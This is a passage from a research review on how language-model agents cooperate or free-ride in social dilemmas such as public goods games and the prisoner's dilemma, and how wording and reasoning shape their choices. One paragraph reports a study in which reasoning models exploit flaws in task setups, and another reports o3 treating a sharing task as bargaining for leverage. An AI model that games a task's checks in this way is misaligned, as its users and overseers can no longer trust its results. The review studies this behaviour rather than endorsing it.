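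### Wording and familiar games

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles that language models have presumably read, so a model may react to the game's name or to the word "cooperate" without working anything out from the payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested this in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* by disguising the game step by step. Two copies of the same model played 50 rounds without writing out any reasoning. The table shows their cooperation rates in percent.

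| Version of the game | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under its usual name | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| As a neutral task, same payoffs | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral task, rescaled payoffs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Also with actions called Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, but only about half the time or less when those labels were removed. The smallest model responded to the game's name instead. It defected in the textbook game and often cooperated when the same payoffs were presented as an unnamed task, though its cooperation rate varied widely from run to run. In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

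Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the 8B model's 32 layers. They used the logit lens to estimate which action the model would choose if it had to answer after each layer. With the usual labels, defection was the more likely choice for about three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperation then jumped to 95% and fell to 39% in the last layer. With the labels Circle and Square, the late jump disappeared. By changing one component of the model's internal state, they could move the probability of cooperation from zero to more than 92%.

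The jump was already present before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Some of what looks like a developer's choice to build a considerate model may therefore come from the text the model was first trained on. The result doesn't extend to every generous model. Li and Shirado asked models to give or keep points and labelled the options with letters, so GPT-4o's giving was probably not a reaction to the word "cooperate".

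Newer models also react to how a game is presented, some more than others. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their stories, the rate of socially best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and a related game, Chicken, fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. It fell by 15 to 30 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-4o. When given only the payoffs without a story, models chose the equilibrium of mutual defection about 91% of the time. Most experiments on selfish agents present a dilemma as a bare payoff table, so they may understate how cooperative the same models would be in a described situation.

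Moral language may also influence agents' choices. In one pair of prompts from *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the payoffs are identical, but one prompt calls the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the other describes them as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tests standard, moralised and risk-focused versions of the same prisoner's dilemma, and calls for such checks before researchers draw scientific claims from simulations.

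Wording doesn't always erase the differences between models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reframed their public goods game as members investing in a community project. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.8 of 20 tokens, almost exactly as before. The reasoning model o1-mini's free-riding rate fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. The researchers conclude that the models' strategic calculations matter more than the phrasing. That is fair for the gap between the two models, but the new phrasing still reduced o1-mini's free-riding substantially, by about a third.

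### When only the reasoning changes

If training and wording decided everything, asking the same model to reason first should change little. In the named prisoner's dilemma, it changed a great deal. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report how far play is from mutual defection, measured as

d = √(2c_A² + 2c_B²)

where c_A and c_B are the two players' rates of cooperation. If both cooperate equally often, d is twice that rate. Asking the models to reason step by step cut cooperation from 100% to about 0% for Llama-3 70B, 22% for Qwen2.5 32B and 15% for Qwen2.5 72B. (One passage in the paper describes the 70B model as fully cooperative when it reasons, but the table of results has it defecting.)

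In another condition, the models reasoned in a private scratchpad before answering. The three larger models then cooperated roughly 40% to 70% of the time on average, with large differences between runs. The smallest model, which had almost always defected, cooperated in about a fifth of its choices. So the size and direction of reasoning's effect varied by model and format.

The prompt for this game stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Removing that statement made almost no difference when models answered directly, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not repeat the check with step-by-step reasoning. A model that reasons step by step may just be following that statement. The researchers also tested the disguised versions only without reasoning, so the drop could occur only when reasoning stops a model from reacting to the word "cooperate".

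Li and Shirado's comparisons of a single model with its thinking mode off and on don't depend on such a hint. Qwen3-30B stopped cooperating in their public goods game when thinking was on, so disposition alone can't explain cooperation. But thinking barely changed how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated, so training still plays a large part in determining how much reasoning matters.

### What the view predicts about spread

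If training and instructions determine how agents behave, a free-rider should affect different partners very differently, and a minority of well-trained agents should keep cooperating in a selfish group. The persona experiments don't test this, because every agent had its personality from the start. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos come closer to testing it, and their results count against the prediction. Their three larger models cooperated with one another in every round. When one of them played the 8B Llama model, which defects in the named game, both players defected in almost every round. The values of d, between 0.07 and 0.09, imply that the larger model cooperated in no more than about three of 50 rounds on average.

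Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this contagion, but the models were responding to their partners, since the same models kept cooperating with cooperative ones. Testing models in pairs also can't show how a cooperative minority would behave in a larger group, where a few cooperators might sustain one another. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* offers some evidence that resistance varies by model, because two of its five models kept contributing alongside scripted free-riders.

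Agents that resist in this way may still lose their users to the free-riders, as the selection view holds. To prevent that, training would have to produce agents that withhold cooperation from free-riders without becoming hostile to everyone else. In one of the Melting Pot experiments, Mosquera and colleagues told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was selfish. The other two aimed 86% of their attacks at him. They had no personality instructions, and to respond selectively they needed to know who was selfish and have a way to stop him.

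The fishery study offers tentative evidence of copying. Gupta and colleagues ran versions in which agents could see how successful neighbours had acted but could not agree on a shared rule. Villages in these versions survived 17.6 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 across all versions, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. They suggest that agents imitated short-term winners, especially when the agents had started with selfish norms. But they didn't track whether individual agents copied a particular neighbour's strategy, so the villages may also have failed because they had no shared rule.

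Selection could act on instructions as well as on models. In the simulations of Willis and colleagues, for example, Selfish prompts spread as users changed what they asked for. Training a model to cooperate by default would not prevent this if the model still follows instructions to be selfish, as all three models did in the public goods game of Huynh and colleagues.

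## Does deeper reasoning itself reduce cooperation?

Thinking made Qwen3-30B stop giving in Li and Shirado's public goods game but hardly changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior, so reasoning does not seem to have one fixed effect on cooperation. Game theory doesn't predict one either, since an extra step of reasoning can lead the same player to cooperate less in some games and more in others. This evidence concerns where selfish strategies come from, not how they spread, but it matters for all three kinds of spread because partners can respond to a free-rider, copy it or lose users to it only once one exists.

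### Staying one step ahead

Level-k models describe players who reason for a limited number of steps. A level-0 player does something simple without considering the other player. A level-1 player assumes the other is at level 0 and chooses the best reply, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on.

The traveler's dilemma, a game in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other, illustrates how deeper reasoning affects cooperation. The table gives a seller's earnings for every pair of prices.

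| Own price | Partner names 5 | Partner names 4 | Partner names 3 | Partner names 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose a level-0 seller names a price of 5. A level-1 seller undercuts it at 4 and earns 6. A level-2 seller undercuts 4 with 3 and earns 5, and a level-3 seller undercuts 3 with 2 and earns 4. The process ends there because no other price earns more than 2 against a seller who names 2.

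When a seller undercuts the partner's price instead of matching it, the seller earns 1 more and the partner earns 3 less. The two sellers together always earn twice the lower price, so the deeper reasoner alone determines their total. Two level-0 sellers earn 5 each, while two level-3 sellers earn 2 each. Yet all of these sellers want to earn as much as possible, and they differ only in how many steps of reasoning they take.

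Level-k players are also overconfident, because each one assumes that everybody else stopped exactly one step earlier. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004, a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level k is

f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A level-k player takes the shares of levels 0 to k − 1, rescales them to add up to one, and replies to that mixture.

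This can stop the undercutting early. With τ at 1.5, a level-2 seller expects 40% of partners to name 5 and 60% to name 4, so it names 3. A level-3 seller expects 28% to name 5, 41% to name 4 and 31% to name 3. It also names 3, which would earn it 4.38 on average, while naming 2 would earn only 4. Sellers at every higher level do the same, because naming 2 earns more than naming 3 only if more than half of the partners name 3, and they never expect that many. An agent with a realistic picture of its partners may therefore undercut less than one that assumes they are all one level below it.

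### Looking further into the future

Depth can also mean looking more rounds ahead, and in a repeated game this favors cooperation. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 3, 1 and 0, a probability δ of 0.8 that another round follows, and a partner that will defect forever once someone defects. Defecting now gains 1 point. An agent that looks one round ahead expects to lose 0.8 in return, so it still defects. An agent that looks two rounds ahead expects to lose 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, an agent that looks h rounds ahead cooperates if

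δ + δ² + … + δ^h ≥ 1

If the agents know which round is the last, foresight again reduces cooperation, because each extra step of backward reasoning leads them to defect one round earlier.

Several recent models take only the first of these steps. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. In the cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers, dropped from 47% to 2% over the same two rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

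GPT-5 Nano cooperated in less than 3% of its choices in every round. A model that reasoned perfectly backward from the last round would play this way, but so would one that defects by default, and Affonso classifies GPT-5 Nano as an unconditional defector. A low cooperation rate therefore doesn't show how deeply a model reasons.

### An evolutionary model of deliberation

Deliberation takes time and effort, so evolution might not favor agents that always stop to think. Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, modeled agents that play prisoner's dilemmas, some with future consequences and some without. An agent that acts on intuition makes the same choice in both kinds of game. An agent that deliberates gives up some of its payoff but can tell which kind of game it is in and choose accordingly.

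Evolution favored only two types of agent. One always defects by intuition. The other cooperates by intuition but uses deliberation to defect when there will be no future consequences. This second type does well when games with future consequences are common enough.

The second type should deliberate when its average gain from doing so exceeds the points it loses by deliberating. Let p be the share of games with future consequences and c the points an agent gives up by cooperating. Among cooperative partners, deliberation changes nothing in games with consequences, because the agent would cooperate anyway. In the other games, it saves the agent c points. The agent doesn't know beforehand which game it is in, so it gains (1 − p)c points on average by deliberating. If three quarters of games have consequences and cooperating means giving up 1 point, the agent should deliberate whenever it would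 lose less than a quarter of a point by doing so.

Deliberation lowers cooperation in this model without making agents more selfish. Intuition already serves the agent's own interest, because it is a rule of thumb that works well across the usual mix of games. Deliberation only identifies the games where that rule works poorly for the agent.

The result depends on how the cost of deliberation varies. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) shows that under other cost distributions, evolution can also produce the opposite type, which defects by intuition and switches to cooperation when it recognises that the game has future consequences. Deliberators in the original model also identify the game correctly. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) later studied imperfect deliberation.

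Some human evidence fits the second type. Rand (2016), in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants. According to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, encouraging intuition raised cooperation only in games where self-interest was always the best option. The 2017 registered replication found no clear causal effect of time pressure in that kind of game, so the evidence remains disputed.

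Bear and Rand's account would explain why GPT-4o gave less in a single-round game when Li and Shirado made it write out reasoning steps. It explains o1's behavior less well. If o1 deliberated like the agents in their account, four copies of it playing repeated rounds should have had good reason to cooperate, but their giving stayed near 20%.

### Larger networks in Gathering and Wolfpack

Years before reasoning models existed, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) that greater capacity could make agents either more or less cooperative. They trained pairs of agents in two simple video games. Each agent was a neural network that learned by trial and error which actions lead to reward. It treated the other agent as part of its surroundings, so it did no level-k reasoning.

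In Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back after a while. A player can fire a beam at its rival, and two hits temporarily remove the rival from the game. The hits earn nothing directly, but the shooter has the apples to itself while the rival is gone. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. A wolf can catch it alone, but both wolves earn more if they are close to each other at the capture.

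Agents with larger networks used the beam more in Gathering and hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute both results to how hard each strategy is to learn. In Gathering, aiming the beam at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, which hardly depends on the other player. In Wolfpack, coordinating a hunt is harder than chasing prey alone. In each game, the extra capacity helped agents learn the harder strategy, which was selfish in Gathering and cooperative in Wolfpack.

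Payoffs alone would not show this difference, because Leibo and colleagues found prisoner's dilemmas in both games when they paired trained agents and measured the payoffs of each combination. The same distinction may apply to language models. Writing a contract that makes cooperation worthwhile, as the models in *CoopEval* did, is harder than defecting, so greater ability could help cooperation there as it did in Wolfpack.

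In both games, agents that gave more weight to future reward defected more readily. In Gathering, firing the beam uses up time now but brings more apples later. Looking ahead can favor aggression when a player can put its rival out of action, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it favors cooperation because a partner will retaliate against defection.

### Seven agents and a choice of institution

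Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested language models in a more complex game than the single-round pool. Seven copies of one model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chose between an institution with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each institution's pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among that institution's members.

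Agents received 20 more tokens a round for sanctions. In the sanctioning institution, an agent could spend one of these to add 1 token to another member's payoff or remove 3. If nobody spends tokens on punishment, an agent earns 52 a round when everybody contributes everything and 40 when nobody contributes. Agents saw five rounds of history, but identity numbers changed each round, so they could not build a personal reputation.

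Sanctions can make contributing the selfish choice. In an institution with all seven agents, an agent that contributes 20 tokens ends up about 15.4 tokens worse off than if it had contributed nothing. But a free-rider would lose 18 tokens if each of the other six spent one punishment token on it, so an agent that wanted only tokens would do better to contribute.

The prompts included no goal, so any goal an agent pursued came from the model. But the prompts weren't entirely neutral. They included an instruction to "reason deeply about the best strategy" and the agent's running payoff, and the sample history that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues print also shows an agent's rank in past rounds. A model could easily interpret this as a competition for tokens.

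High contributions in the table are those of 15 tokens or more, and free-riding means contributing 5 or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | High contributions | Free-riding | Chose sanctions | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 77% | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 83% | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
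| o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 44% | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0% | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 11% | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 66% | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |

Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every traditional one. But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, while the traditional ones came from three developers, so the gap could partly reflect how OpenAI trained its reasoning models.

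The last three rows compare o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose with effort, but its free-riding share fell to zero at medium effort and then rose to 30% at high effort, so neither measure alone describes the change. At low and medium effort, agents mostly contributed the same moderate amount each time, such as 10 tokens. At high effort, 69 of the 105 choices were high contributions, 31 were free-riding and only five lay in between. The high-effort data come from a single run, which is too few to tell whether effort caused this split or the group happened to fall into conflict.

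Contributing more did not make the high-effort agents richer. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so an average contribution of 12.6 should have raised earnings to about 47.5 tokens a round. The agents earned 37.0, less than if everyone had kept everything. Rewards only move tokens between agents, whereas each punishment token destroys four, so punishment accounts for the missing 10.6. By the same calculation, agents lost about 1.9 tokens a round to punishment at low effort and 5.2 at medium, so in this small sample both contributions and punishment rose with effort.

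### The reasons that agents stated

Every agent had to write a short reason before giving its decision, so the traditional models also did some reasoning before they chose. GPT-4o then sorted these reasons into 15 categories, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues grouped the agents by how their contributions developed and compared the groups.

Agents that became more cooperative cited fostering cooperation as a reason for their choices 63 percentage points more often than agents that increasingly defected, and cited influencing how the game would go 38 points more often. The defecting agents more often cited equilibrium play (by 32 points), free-riding (by 28) and a wish to keep things simple (by 27). One would not expect agents that defect because they think harder to cite simplicity more often.

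The researchers grouped agents by their behavior and then compared what the agents wrote. This establishes that the agents' writing matches their behavior, but not which one produced the other.

In one printed example, a Llama agent wrote that contributing would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff", and added that it might influence others' rewards. In another, an o1-mini agent in the institution without sanctions wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Both agents gave their own payoff as a reason. The Llama agent's argument is wrong if only the pool counts, but it could be right where others reward contributors. The o1-mini agent's arithmetic was correct for the institution it was in, but it ignored the option of joining the other one.

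### Turning reasoning up and down within one model

Comparing two generations of models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the generations also differ in other ways. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), which compares older and newer models over 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, lists training data, human-feedback procedures, scale and safety tuning among these other differences.

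Affonso tested two models with thinking off and on, along with DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which are separately trained. The table gives cooperation rates in percent, first without thinking and then with it, combined across ten games and all partners.

| Model | All choices | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 → 39.3 | 68.5 → 67.9 | 5.1 → 3.7 |
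| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 → 26.5 | 54.0 → 50.1 | 11.1 → 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 31.0 → 36.6 | 54.8 → 50.7 | 8.8 → 22.8 |

Thinking raised scores for strategic depth, or how many steps ahead a model reasons, in all three pairs, but it hardly changed how often Claude and Gemini cooperated. Those scores come partly from the beauty contest, a game in which the player whose number is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-1 player expects the others to average 50 and names 33, while a level-2 player expects them to name 33 and names 22. People typically start at around 37.

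The DeepSeek result is the opposite of what Li and Shirado found. R1 gave less than V3 in all of their cooperation games. Their games lasted a single round, while Affonso's were repeated, which could explain the difference. An agent that thinks ahead has a reason to cooperate only if the game is repeated.

The comparison of o3-mini at three effort settings was a finer test because it varied the amount of thinking instead of switching it on or off. But effort settings may be a weak way to vary reasoning. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) measured how much text two models produced at each setting. The length barely changed on arithmetic and changed modestly on harder tasks. The setting seems to limit how much a model can think, while training determines how much it does think. A study that finds no effect of effort may not have changed the reasoning much, so experimenters need to report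 the length of reasoning as well as the setting.

Evidence from outside social dilemmas points to a small and uneven effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models exploit flaws in a task's setup. All six models in the effort comparison did so more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. For every model, more effort reduced exploitation in at least one task. In a simulated sales task, for example, more reasoning reduced exploitation by the Claude models but increased it for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

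Cooperation can also collapse without explicit reasoning. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds models could see. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered without reasoning and cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round, but only 25% when it could see 80. The collapse varied widely between runs, and the researchers describe it as unstable behavior, unlike the systematic retaliation they saw with reasoning.

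### What an instruction to maximise points leaves open

The newer models in *CoopEval* defected in single-round games with or without reasoning. Solving these games takes one comparison, which a capable model can probably make without writing out its reasoning. The prompt also told each model to maximise its own points, so the models didn't need reasoning to arrive at that goal. A model that understands the game and follows the instruction will defect whether or not it reasons first.

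This makes the result poor evidence that the models are selfish by default. It shows how they act when their user asks for points, and giving points away would have meant disobeying. The cleanest evidence of the instruction's effect comes from Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game, where a similar instruction nearly ended Claude Haiku 4.5's contributions when there was no risk to avert. Two of the models in *CoopEval*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, also cooperated in most of the prisoner's dilemma stories in *GT-HarmBench*, though the instruction was not the only difference between those stories and bare payoff games.

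Some models defect without being told to maximise points. Affonso's sample prompt gives only the rules, the history and a question, and GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5% of its choices overall, compared with 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two models faced different sets of partners, which affects these totals. But after a partner had cooperated, GPT-5 Nano still cooperated only 2% of the time, compared with 93% for Opus. Models have different defaults, and an experiment that tells them all to maximise points can't show how they behave without that instruction.

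### A different answer or a different game

Reasoning can lower cooperation by helping a model find the best strategy for the game as posed, or by changing how the model interprets the game. These two effects are hard to tell apart in a public goods game, because a model will keep its tokens whether it was told to maximise them or decided to do so itself.

A task in which agents lose nothing by helping separates the two, because even a selfish agent gains nothing by holding back. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gave agents such a task, in which they needed information from one another, and examined their private notes. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times. Both o3 and GPT-5-mini wrote of trades, although the task had no market or money and sharing freely was better than any trading strategy. Calculating the best answer, at any depth, would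 not have led them to treat the task as a contest.

Reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, planned to fulfil other agents' requests first to build goodwill. GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever withheld anything on purpose but still did badly because it made mistakes. Comparing different models doesn't show whether o3's idea of bargaining came from its reasoning or its training.

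*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) provides within-model evidence that thinking can change how models interpret language. When somebody says that some of the guests have left, listeners normally infer that others are still there. With more thinking, models more often took "some" literally, as compatible with "all". In their reasoning, they first considered the ordinary meaning and then dismissed it. The researchers traced the effect to particular stages of training in two model families, and the stages differed between the two. Something similar could happen in social dilemmas, though this is a conjecture. If a prompt calls a pool a common project, a model might first consider that members of a project are expected to contribute, then dismiss this because the rules don't require it.

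An experiment could test whether deeper reasoning itself reduces cooperation by running a model with thinking on and off, both with and without a stated goal. If the model gives less with thinking on even when the prompt asks it to maximise the group's total, thinking is interfering with how it carries out the task. If it gives less only when the prompt states no goal, the model is supplying a selfish goal as it reasons.

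The existing evidence favors the second possibility for the early reasoning models. GPT-4o added the aim of maximising self-interest partway through its reasoning, and o1-mini did much the same in a game with no stated goal. In comparisons within two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, strategic depth increased but cooperation barely changed. Depth alone is therefore a poor explanation of selfish behaviour. The goal a model assumes when nobody has given it one matters more, and developers can change that goal without making the model reason less.

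## Do cooperative agents respond to free-riders in their group?

Selfish behavior can spread by response only if the other agents in a group notice it and contribute less themselves. GPT-4o did this when Li and Shirado grouped it with o1. But agents that always contribute or always defect don't respond to their partners' behavior, so a free-rider's influence depends on the rule its partners follow. Economists have studied such rules in people for decades.

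### Conditional cooperation in people

In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked participants in a public goods game how much they would give for each amount the others might give. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About a third gave nothing, no matter how much the others gave.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used the same method with 140 students in Zurich. Each student had 20 tokens and belonged to a group of four, and every token given returned 0.4 tokens to each member. The students filled in a table with how much they would give for each whole-number average, from 0 to 20, that the other three might give. The table determined the real contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so students had a reason to answer truthfully.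 By this measure, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free-riders. Another 12% gave more as others gave more, up to a point, and then gave less. The remaining 10% fitted none of these patterns.

The same students also played ten rounds with new partners each time, and contributions fell in all six sessions. In half of the sessions, students played these rounds before filling in the tables. Their tables looked much like those of students who had not yet played, so experiencing the decline had changed how much they gave but not the rule they followed. This is what we would expect if they were responding to what others gave. If they had learned or copied free-riding, their tables should have been more selfish.

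A small example shows how such a rule can end cooperation. Suppose three agents start by giving all of their 100 points and a fourth gives nothing, so the average is 75. In the next round, the three match that average and give 75 each, which brings the average down to 56. They then give 56 each, and it falls to 42. In general, with one free-rider in a group of n, the average in round t is

A_t = 100 · ((n − 1)/n)^t

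In a group of four with one free-rider, the average contribution falls below 6 points by the tenth round. None of the three matchers has become selfish, and four matchers would have kept giving 100 points each indefinitely. The free-rider loses too. If the pool is doubled, as in the earlier examples, it earns 250 points in the first round, 213 in the second and 184 in the third, while a member of a fully cooperative group earns 200 every round.

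In a group of 64, the average would still be about 85 after ten rounds, because a single free-rider has little effect on it. But one free-rider is enough to stop the strict conditional cooperators discussed under selection from cooperating. The fragility of large groups therefore depends on both how many free-riders they contain and how sharply their members respond.

Removing the free-rider would not bring contributions back up in the group of four. If another matcher took its place after the third round, all four would keep giving 42 points, since no one gives more than the last average. Contributions would rise only if someone gave more first, which people seem willing to do. Fischbacher and Gächter cite a 1988 experiment by the economist James Andreoni in which cooperation resumed after a restart. Andreoni later attributed the usual decline in cooperation to "frustrated attempts at kindness".

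Contributions can fall in a group of people even without a free-rider. According to the average table, a student who expected the others to give 10 tokens was willing to give only about 5. If everybody followed that table and expected the others to repeat their last contributions, giving would fall from 8 tokens to 4.4, then to 2.8, and level off below 2. The real decline was slower, at about 0.64 tokens a round, partly because students revised their expectations gradually. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who matched their expectations exactly, contributions stayed at 8 tokens. A free-rider can therefore be blamed for a decline that would have happened anyway because the other members give slightly less than they expect from others.

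### Defection and cooperation in human networks

The Zurich students learned only their group's total, but *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) analysed an experiment in which people saw what each of their neighbors had done. About 20 online participants at a time played in a network where one in five possible pairs started out linked. In each round, participants chose whether to give up 50 points per neighbor so that every neighbor gained 100. They could not treat neighbors differently. Links stayed fixed in one condition. In the other two, participants could add or drop some neighbors after each round, with 10% of pairs open to change in the "viscous" networks and 30% in the "fluid" ones.

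In all three conditions, people who had just cooperated were more likely to defect in the next round if they had more defecting neighbors. The pooled estimate implies that the odds of defecting were about 15 times as high when all neighbors defected as when none did. A person with a 10% chance of defecting when no neighbors defected would therefore have about a 63% chance when all of them did.

Cooperation was contagious too, but less strongly. For people who had just defected, the odds of switching to cooperation were about 3.5 times higher if all their neighbors had cooperated than if none had, which would raise a 10% chance to 28%. In the fluid networks, this effect appeared only from about the fifth round. Before then, defectors often switched to cooperation even when their neighbors defected. Jordan and colleagues suggest that these defectors wanted to attract new partners, which makes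 sense only while people are still forming links.

The researchers had expected fluid networks to weaken the spread of defection as well, because a cooperator could drop a defecting neighbor and go on cooperating with the rest, but this did not happen. They suggest that people wanted to retaliate and did not wait for a chance to cut the link. If so, cooperators were responding to the defectors. But participants could also have been imitating the behavior that was common around them, and the two explanations can't be separated in this experiment. They are less likely to have been copying whoever earned most, because they did not see their neighbors' earnings.

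Jordan and colleagues review earlier studies of fixed networks that found a stronger asymmetry, in which defection spread and cooperation did not. Those studies showed people their neighbors' payoffs, and defectors usually earned more, which may have discouraged people from switching to cooperation. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* also found no spread of cooperation, contrary to a 2010 analysis by Fowler and Christakis that reported cascades reaching three steps. In the data behind that analysis, people joined a new group every round, so a "step" partly linked a person's behavior to their own earlier behavior.

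### Human-like totals from different rules

If language models followed the human rule, these results would predict fairly well how a free-rider affects a group of AI agents. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* tested whether they do by having nine open-weight models repeat a large human experiment. In one version, 625 players each had four neighbors on a grid. For each neighbor, a player earned 7 if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. The prompts called the two actions GREEN and BROWN to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

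The models cooperated at very different rates. Llama 4's overall cooperation rate came closest to that of people, with an early decline followed by a stable level, so the researchers used it for the remaining tests. Its match with the human rate is therefore partly a result of how they chose the model. On the grid, people cooperated 37% of the time on average and Llama 4 agents 29%. Individual cooperation rates varied much more among people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 among the agents.

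The researchers then calculated how likely a player was to cooperate for each share of cooperating neighbors, separately for players who had just cooperated and those who had just defected. After cooperating, the agents' probabilities typically differed from the human ones by about 40 percentage points on the grid and 36 on an irregular network. The agents often responded more sharply than people did to changes in the share of cooperating neighbors. After defecting on the grid, their probability of cooperating changed in the opposite direction from people's as that share rose. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought the probabilities closer to the human ones, but a clear difference remained.

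Agents that follow different rules can produce the same average rate of cooperation. A population in which everyone cooperates 30% of the time regardless of others has the same average as one in which some agents respond strongly to others and have settled at 30%. Adding free-riders wouldn't change how agents in the first population behave, but it could end cooperation in the second. Agents on this grid also gained nothing by withdrawing cooperation from defectors, because a player earned nothing from a defecting neighbor either way. Their choices therefore can't show how they would act if withdrawing saved them money.

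### Agents that give less beside free-riders

The cleanest test is to place a model beside partners whose behavior the experimenter controls. In an early example, *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) gave each model four cooperative neighbors for five rounds, then replaced the neighbors with defectors in stages until only one cooperator was left. Their results and discussion sections are consistent only about GPT-4's reaction. In the results, they report that GPT-4 and Claude began with high cooperation and dropped almost to zero, while GPT-3.5 and Mixtral cooperated about half of the time at first and less later. In the discussion, they name GPT-4 and Mistral as the models that adapted and describe the others as playing randomly.

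In the rest of that study, the models matched human patterns poorly. In earlier experiments, people arranged in a ring had kept cooperating when the benefit of cooperation, divided by its cost, exceeded their number of neighbors. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 50% of the time, whatever the benefit and number of neighbors. GPT-4 responded to both, but it cooperated more in randomly mixed groups than in fixed networks, the reverse of what people do. These models are now old, and Han and colleagues had told them to pretend to be human.

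Huynh and colleagues ran a similar test on five newer models in their game with a target of 120 units. Each model played with five scripted partners that either all contributed nothing or all contributed the maximum of 4 units a round. The table shows the model's average contributions over a game. The figures for copies of the same model cover games at low and high risk, while the others also include moderate risk.

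| Model | Beside copies of itself | Beside partners that never pay, before the target is lost | After the target is lost | Beside partners that always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.6 | 0.2 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 17.8 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 19.6 | 11.1 | 32.9 |

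When a model plays with five partners that never contribute, the group can no longer reach the target after round six, or after round seven if the model has contributed the maximum every round. Before that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 1.3 and 1.4 units a round, compared with 2 when they played with copies of themselves. Both models cut back while the target was still mathematically possible, then stopped contributing.

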